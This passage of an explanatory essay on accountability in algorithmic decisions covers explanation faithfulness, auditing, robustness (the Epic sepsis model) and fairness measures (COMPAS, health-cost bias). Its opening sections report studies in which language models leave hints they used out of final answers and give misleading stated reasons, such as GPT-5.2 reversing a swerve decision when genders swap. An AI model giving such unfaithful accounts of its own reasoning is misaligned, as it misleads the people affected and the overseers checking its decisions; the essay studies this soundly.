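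Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If a lender sent applicants only the final answer, the applicants would usually see no mention of the hint. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

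Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still be relevant to the answer, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can also be faithful. Other studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggest that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On some questions, however, models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the written steps to the difficulty of the task. Many loan applications might be easy enough for a model to decide without its written steps, in which case those steps would be weak evidence of why it refused someone.

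Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then tried to predict what the decision would be if one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the gain in accuracy as a fraction of the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30 per cent.

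Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11 to 36.5 per cent. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger, so they seem to contain information that other models lack. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

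About 6 to 9 per cent of the explanations for the commercial models in the study were highly misleading. A developer looking for patterns across thousands of decisions could still learn a good deal from such a set of explanations, but an applicant has only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

Another method tests whether a model's stated reason affects its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models questions such as which film's director died later, and had them name a fact missing from the profile of a film they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence containing that fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice to the rejected film more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect did not clearly replicate in a second group of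 three. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect when added to the profile of the film the model had named than to another candidate's, so some of the influence came from where the text was added rather than what it contained. The study is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons sometimes affected the choice.

All these tests are indirect because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can directly observe the decision process that a faithful explanation is supposed to describe. A lender that uses a language model should therefore check the stated reason against the model's behaviour before sending it to the applicant. If the reason is missed payments, the lender can remove them from the application and see whether the model still refuses it.

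### Readable models or tested accuracy

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by using only readable models for high-stakes decisions. When data consist of meaningful features, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well, contrary to the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In her team's work predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results let the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions by more than that difference.

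Rudin also argues that explanations of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An approximation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. Even an approximation that always agrees may rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

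This argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole model, but less well against a counterfactual, which makes a claim about one applicant that the lender can check exactly. Bücker and colleagues also dispute her view of credit scoring. They report that complex models can predict better than scorecards and, with suitable explanation methods, be about as interpretable. The studies of conflicting explanations make the claim about interpretability hard to accept in general, although an auditor might learn enough by using several methods together.

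In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) defends using uninterpretable models in medicine. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they were right to, because it relieved pain. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully testing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it gets its results. Insisting on explanations could lead to less accurate diagnoses.

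Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to. Rudin thinks a readable model can usually be as accurate as an unreadable one, and London's argument applies when it can't. The choice then depends on whether the unreadable model really is more accurate and whether anyone can test that. A hospital can compare a model's reading of a scan with a later biopsy. Our lender can't test its model as thoroughly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its data also consist of meaningful features, and Rudin expects simple models to do well on data like that. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, whereas a refused applicant may have a legal right to reasons. Rudin therefore has the better case for the lender, while London has the better case for a tumour detector that has found more cancers in a well-run trial.

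Approximate explanations of such a detector may still help doctors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that these explanations can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system, make the doctor and system more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. Researchers can measure these benefits, so London's standard of testing applies to the explanations too.

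### How explanations reduce an auditor's work

An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals can check whether the lender's model uses district by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in district. Most pairs will get the same decision even if the model uses district, because both applications are far from the threshold. If 1 pair in 100 would get different decisions, she needs about 300 random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

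*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proved that, with the right explanation, an auditor may need only one query to check whether a model uses a feature such as the applicant's district. If the model is linear, it multiplies each feature by a weight and refuses the applicant if the sum is too high. The explanation is the closest application that would have got the opposite result, and it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights for missed payments, debt and district are 3, 4 and 0, and the applicant's sum is 5 above the limit, the closest approved application reduces missed payments by 0.6 units and debt by 0.8, and leaves district unchanged. If the weight for district were 1, the explanation would change district too. One explanation therefore shows whether the model uses district, though it also reveals the proportions of the weights.

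The auditor and the applicant need different counterfactuals from the same model. The proof requires the exact closest application. An explanation written for an applicant usually changes only one thing, such as a missed payment, so the auditor can't learn anything about district from it.

Other types of explanation give an auditor weaker guarantees. An anchor describes a range of inputs that would get the same result, such as all applicants with low savings who want a loan of more than 31 months. In the worst case, the auditor learns no more from anchors than from the decisions alone, but in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to reconstruct a linear model by more than half. For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of questions and answers that led to the applicant's result. An auditor might still have to explore the whole tree, but on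 average these paths helped greatly. In a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit defaults, an auditor using the paths needed 54 queries to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

All of this assumes that the lender answers truthfully. The auditor can easily check that a counterfactual reverses the decision, but checking that no closer one exists can be very hard. If the lender answered every query with a model other than the one it uses for decisions, the auditor couldn't tell from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party run the model. A cryptographic commitment would also help, since the lender could then prove that each decision came from the model it had committed to.

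### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how the applicant came to be refused, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the refusal was right. London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who defined justifications as explanations of why a system's actions "are reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". The explanation might be that two missed payments raised the applicant's estimated risk to 0.24, above the threshold of 0.20. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show that missed payments predict default, that it has good reason not to lend above 0.20, and that the law allows it to decide this way.

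A correct explanation can show that a decision lacks a justification. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a model, trained on 1,000 credit records, that rejected an applicant but would have accepted the same person if the requested amount had been 38 higher. The counterfactual is true, but it is hard to see why asking for more money should make someone a safer borrower. This gives the applicant a good argument against the decision, and only a person at the lender can answer it.

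A person can also challenge a decision without knowing how the model reached it, as Walmsley (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*. If the lender's file includes a stranger's debt, the applicant only needs to see the file and prove the mistake. Walmsley therefore suggests that where nobody can explain a system, the right to contest its results may be an acceptable substitute for an explanation. This works for errors of fact, but less well when the applicant suspects discrimination, because, as he acknowledges, an organisation can usually find some plausible argument for a single decision. Unequal treatment is easier to detect in statistics covering many people, which an explanation of one applicant's result doesn't contain.

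## Robustness: whether the system keeps behaving as specified

If a lender refuses an applicant because of her arrears and she clears them, she is relying on the model to judge her next application the same way. A robust model keeps performing as its developers specified when something changes. Researchers use the term in at least three senses. A model is stable if small changes to an application, such as a rounding error in someone's income, don't change the decision. Its performance carries over if it predicts about as well in a recession, or among a new branch's customers, as it did in testing. Its decisions are consistent if other models trained on the same data, with the same overall accuracy, would have made the same decisions about the same people.

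A model can have any of these properties without the others. If every applicant's score is far from the threshold, rounding errors won't change any decisions, but a recession could make the model's predictions about who defaults badly wrong. Another model might predict equally well in good and bad years, even though a different model with the same accuracy would reject different applicants.

### Small changes to an application

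Suppose the lender scores applicants on two features. The debt ratio is the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments, and the late-payment rate is the share of her past payments that were late. The lender multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, adds the results, and refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.60 and a late-payment rate of 0.40 scores 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the lender refuses her.

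If each feature can move by at most ε, the score can move by at most ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. The smallest ε that brings her to the threshold is therefore

ε = |s − t| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where s is her score, t is the threshold and the w's are the weights. Here that is 0.02 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.02. Since the lender refuses people at exactly 0.50, lowering both features by just over 0.02 reverses the refusal. Changing one feature alone takes more: just over 0.033 for the debt ratio, or 0.05 for the late-payment rate.

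These are small amounts. If she earns £2,500 a month and has made 50 payments, her file shows £1,500 a month in debt payments and 20 late payments. If a clerk had overstated her debts by £60 a month and marked one punctual payment as late, those errors would have turned an approval into a refusal.

The lender could specify that recording errors of up to 0.01 in each feature must never change a decision. The rule meets this standard for the applicant at 0.52 but not for people between 0.49 and 0.51. The lender could send their files to a loan officer, since any threshold will leave some people this close to it. Sensitivity is sometimes desirable, because someone who has really paid off a debt wants her score to fall. A neural network has no such simple formula, so an auditor has to search for the smallest change that reverses a decision.

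### Stating what the model should do

Cooper and colleagues argue that robustness is part of accountability because testing for it requires first defining exactly how the model should perform, both in ordinary conditions and in unlikely or hostile ones. Developers then have a reason to look for ways to prevent departures from that definition, and to find and correct those that occur. A forum can also use the definition as a standard for judging the departures.

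A stated expectation also weakens the excuse that bugs are inevitable, one of Nissenbaum's barriers. When the accuracy of a skin cancer detector drops, its developers can blame a bug, even if the real cause is carelessness or patients unlike those in the training data. But if they have promised 94 per cent accuracy, a hospital that checks 1,000 scans should expect about 60 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 75. If it finds 110, the developers need an explanation other than chance.

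However, the promise can become an excuse for any error within the 6 per cent, even though people decided to accept that level. Randomness can also become an excuse. Developers often shuffle the training examples, and Cooper and colleagues note that the order alone can make a surprising difference to a tumour detector's performance. A missed tumour then looks like chance, even though somebody chose which version of the detector to use.

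Cooper and colleagues are nonetheless hopeful that expectations about robustness could change as expectations about fairness did. Computer scientists came to expect developers to look for unfairness and correct it, although they could have dismissed unfair results as inevitable too.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had adequately tested it.

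Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They didn't need to see inside the model to compare its scores with the hospital's records of who developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, but the researchers found 0.63.

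At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of all stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. About 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

The Michigan team tested Epic's model at a new hospital and also used a different definition of sepsis, so the study can't show how much of the gap between its results and Epic's came from the definition and how much from the patients. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can be good at predicting when doctors will act and still give them little new information. The Michigan team's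 definition was closer to those of Medicare, the public insurer, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

Other studies suggest that the model's performance also depended on the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 across external tests of the original model.

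Conditions can also change within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the share with an alert would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent, and it reached 21 per cent. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. The increase still shows that a hospital needs someone who notices such a change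 and has the power to turn the system off.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the original at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The table gives the results when each system sets its alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

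| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more cases than it intended. Each hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend.

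The results may also overstate the model's performance. It can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which the alerts may have prompted, though sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

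*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version in which clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not change treatment. The model scored patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for more than five months in 2024. The researchers then evaluated the same scores, for the same 198,494 visits, against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in clinical research, and 0.94 under one based on a measure of hospital quality.

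The mix of patients made an even larger difference. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital. A contract guaranteeing an AUC of at least 0.85 would therefore mean little unless it also specified the definition of sepsis and which patients to count.

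### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lender's model was wrong about 140 of the 1,000 past borrowers. Suppose its developers had trained another model that was also wrong about 140. Whenever the two models disagree about whether someone will default, exactly one of them is wrong. They could therefore agree about everyone, if they make the same mistakes, or disagree about as many as 280 people, if their mistakes never overlap. We can't tell from their accuracy how often they disagree. An applicant whom only the lender's model would refuse can ask why the lender chose it, and the lender can't answer that it is more accurate.

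In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured a closely related problem: how often a prediction depends on which past cases happened to be in the training data. They trained 100 simple models to predict reoffending, using random samples of the training records in COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants. All 100 models made the same prediction about one person but split evenly over another.

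Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, it is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

With 100 models, self-consistency is 1 when they all agree, about 0.70 when they split 82 to 18, and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The researchers also trained 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their prediction would have been more or less a matter of chance, depending on which model a court happened to use. Cooper's later dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), connects this kind of arbitrariness with legal rules against arbitrary decisions and the right to due process.

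The problem is worse on some datasets than others. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, most people had self-consistency scores above 0.9. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since all the models can make the same wrong prediction.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found more agreement in a system that is in use. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to classify inmates as low, medium or high risk, and the classification informs parole decisions. The researchers used records of 17,542 releases to search for simple scoring models nearly as accurate as the best one. The models weighted the features differently but agreed about individuals substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. The existence of many good models therefore doesn't show that decisions are arbitrary. To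 show that, developers would have to count how often the models disagree about individuals.

They also have to decide what to do about people the models disagree about. Cooper, Lee and colleagues had the models vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency fell below 0.75. On the income data, the error rate was 17 per cent for single models and 8 per cent for the predictions that were not withheld. It was close to 40 per cent for the people set aside, so a single model would often have been wrong about them anyway. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly found that abstaining made medical predictions more accurate and less arbitrary. But on COMPAS, this approach would have withheld almost half of the random forests' predictions. Voting in two rounds withholds fewer predictions but produces more errors. Somebody still has to decide the withheld cases, and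 may be no more consistent than the models.

Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. This seems reasonable when the state is deciding about someone's liberty, because it can't easily justify relying on the harsher of two equally accurate predictions. But this rule will also classify more future reoffenders as low risk, and external auditors had already found that RisCanvi missed many of them. A lender that approved everyone whom at least one good model would approve would similarly have more defaults. Disagreement between lenders can help borrowers, because someone refused by one may be accepted by another. If every lender used the same model, the people it wrongly rejected would be refused everywhere.

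Human decision-makers may reduce the effect of some of the arbitrariness. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data for a selective American university. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for over 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the average applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

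This result applies to experts who read whole applications and treat the score as one piece of evidence among many. The university never accepted or rejected anyone on the score alone. Our lender refuses everyone who scores above its threshold, so any arbitrariness in the score directly affects its decisions.

### Product quality and accountability

One could object that robustness is a quality of a product, like the strength of a bridge, and not part of accountability. In Bovens's sense, a lender with a fragile model would be accountable if it answered every question from its regulator, admitted the faults and paid the fine, while a hospital that ran an excellent model but answered to nobody would not be.

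The objection is right about robustness itself. Cooper and colleagues concede that developers can use technical claims about robustness to state what they expect, but that these claims don't settle when a departure from that expectation calls for a remedy. The Epic case supports this. Epic had stated how well its model performed, and the Michigan researchers found that it did much worse by their definition. Epic later changed the model, though the studies don't establish that the criticism was the reason. According to Epic's own figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cites the model as an example of an "accountability vacuum", in which it isn't clear who is responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system.

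Despite this objection, a forum still needs a statement of what the model should do. If Epic had never published a figure, an AUC of 0.63 would still have been poor, but nobody could have said that it fell short of what Epic had reported. The forum also has to accept the statement, because a vendor free to choose the definition of sepsis can choose the one under which its model does best. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that predict reoffending, to be robust, but only to an "appropriate" level, so somebody still has to set the number.

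Our lender's specification could include what happens when the model falls short. In its test, the model would have approved 840 borrowers, of whom 40, or about 5 per cent, defaulted. The lender could commit to reporting the default rate among approved borrowers to the regulator every quarter, and to stop using the model if the rate stayed above 7 per cent for two quarters. The regulator would then know what to check and what to demand. The default rate would show if the model had begun to approve too many bad risks, but not if it had begun to refuse too many good ones. To detect that, the lender would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejects and see whether they repay.

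## Bias and fairness: a measured difference and a judgement about it

Lending to a few rejected applicants would also show the lender whether its model rejects applicants who would repay more often in one group than in another. Such a difference is a bias, and an analyst can measure it without deciding whether it is wrong. Deciding that requires a standard of fairness, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

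Some authors combine the measured difference and the judgement about it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, for example, describes bias as performance disparities that lead to unfair or harmful outcomes. If the two are kept separate, a lender and its critic can agree that the model wrongly refuses 7 per cent of good payers born in the country and 20 per cent of those born abroad, and argue only about whether the lender has a good enough reason for the difference.

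An estimate can be free of bias and still lead to an unfair decision. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who are less likely to hire people with a disability, which makes it harder for them to repay a loan. A model that estimates a higher risk of default for these people may be accurate, but a lender that refuses them loans because of that estimate adds to the harm the employers did. An unequal outcome can also be defensible. Hospitals invite far more women than men for breast screening because women get far more breast cancer.

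### Where bias comes from

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Developers often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they train the model on a substitute. If the substitute is systematically wrong, the model has label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of using arrests as a substitute for crimes. It cites a study of Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas, so Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than white people who did the same.

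*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found label bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

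The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. Black patients were sicker at the same score because they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. The algorithm didn't use race, and an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have passed it.

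The researchers simulated an algorithm without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because it used illnesses that no algorithm would know about in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The patients selected by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, compared with 12.1 per cent for those selected by the chronic-conditions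 model, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money had some reason to prefer the total-cost label despite its bias.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The bias was therefore largely fixable once someone had the data to find it. The researchers had an unusual amount of data: the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and the patients' medical records. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reports a method that identified the less biased label from only 1,024 patients' records. But the 2019 study didn't name the algorithm or its developer, so a patient who read it could not tell whether her own hospital had used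 the algorithm. Eight leading insurers declined to comment when Scientific American asked about it for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

Features can introduce bias too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model whose features included sinusitis and colon cancer screening. These have little to do with strokes but reflect how often someone uses health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

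An extra feature can also make label bias worse. Suppose a man and a woman have the same arrest record, but only the woman lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up that record there, so if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, she has probably offended less and is less likely to offend again. She is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise her risk score if it is given her neighbourhood, although it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved, under fairly general conditions, that developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated in opposite directions with the label and the true outcome. Since developers rarely observe the true outcome, they have to assume the direction of its correlation with the feature and be ready to defend that assumption.

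Sampling bias arises when the training data don't represent the people the model will be used on. Kusner and Loftus think that face-detection software that often fails to detect Black faces was probably trained mostly on white ones. The lender's records cover only people it approved. If its loan officers used to approve immigrants only when they seemed exceptionally reliable, the immigrants in its records will have repaid unusually often, and the model will overestimate how likely new immigrant applicants are to repay. Sampling bias can therefore favour the group that suffered the original discrimination.

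Removing a protected attribute from the data doesn't remove its influence, because other features can act as proxies for it. For example, an address often predicts someone's race fairly accurately (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). The effects of proxies can be hard to see in a model's results. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes models in which one feature works against a group and another works in its favour, so the effects cancel out and overall refusal rates are equal. His test trains a second model to predict people's group from the Shapley values behind the first model's decisions. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. This standard is demanding, because the second model could also succeed if one group simply had lower incomes, and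 somebody would still have to judge whether income was a legitimate reason for the difference.

### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed many formulas for fairness, and most disputes involve three of them. Let A be an applicant's group, let Y = 1 if she would default and 0 if she would repay, and let Ŷ = 1 if the model flags her for refusal and 0 if it doesn't. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

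Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal error rates require it to flag the same share of each group's good payers, and to miss the same share of each group's defaulters:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal predictive value requires a flag to mean the same thing in each group, so that the same share of flagged people would default:

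P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Demographic parity ignores who would repay. American employment guidance uses a looser version, in which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If an employer offers jobs to 25 per cent of women who apply, it should offer them to at least 20 per cent of men. The lender that proved its approval rates were 84.8 and 82.4 per cent would pass this test easily, even if all the immigrants it refused were good payers. A test for equal error rates would expose that problem. Equal error rates matter most to a good payer, who wants the same chance of approval whatever her group, while the loan officer cares most about equal predictive value, without which there would be a reason to treat two people with the same flag differently.

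Another approach, individual fairness, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. It avoids comparing groups, but somebody has to define "similar". For example, two applicants with the same abilities may have different incomes because an employer discriminated against one of them, and this requirement doesn't determine whether they count as similar.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups. In the first group, 40 per cent defaulted, and in the second, 20 per cent did. The model appears to treat the groups alike, because in each group it flags 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are defaulters.

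| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 400 | 200 |
| Repaid | 600 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Good payers flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers flagged | 13.3% | 5% |

A good payer in the first group is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in the second. The model flags 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so it also fails demographic parity.

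The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group that defaults, FNR the share of its defaulters that the model misses, FPR the share of its good payers that the model flags, and PPV the predictive value, the share of flags that are right. As a fraction of the whole group, correct flags are p(1 − FNR) and wrong flags are (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's equation:

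FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The refusal rate among good payers is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.133 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same share of missed defaulters but different default rates, their good payers must face different refusal rates. The only useful exception is a model that never flags a good payer.

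The lender could refuse good payers at the same rate in both groups, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept the predictive value at 80 per cent and refused 5 per cent of the first group's good payers, it would catch only 120 of that group's 400 defaulters. It could instead use a less accurate model for the second group, so that it refused 13.3 per cent of good payers in both groups. That would equalise the error rates but turn away about 67 more good payers and help nobody in the first group.

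Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They wanted scores to be calibrated, so that of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent default. They also wanted good payers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

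x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 0.667 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the same x and y can't satisfy both equations. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same default rate, or if prediction is perfect, with every good payer scoring 0 and every defaulter 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when the data are close to one of these exceptions. Their proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a committee of loan officers wouldn't avoid the problem.

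### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs followed a public argument about COMPAS, the American risk score for defendants. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and counted those arrested again within two years as having reoffended. The table gives the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

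| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those at higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the predictive values were what mattered, and these were nearly equal. It declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The dispute didn't depend on those calculations, because both sides' figures were about right. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51 and 39 per cent, a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

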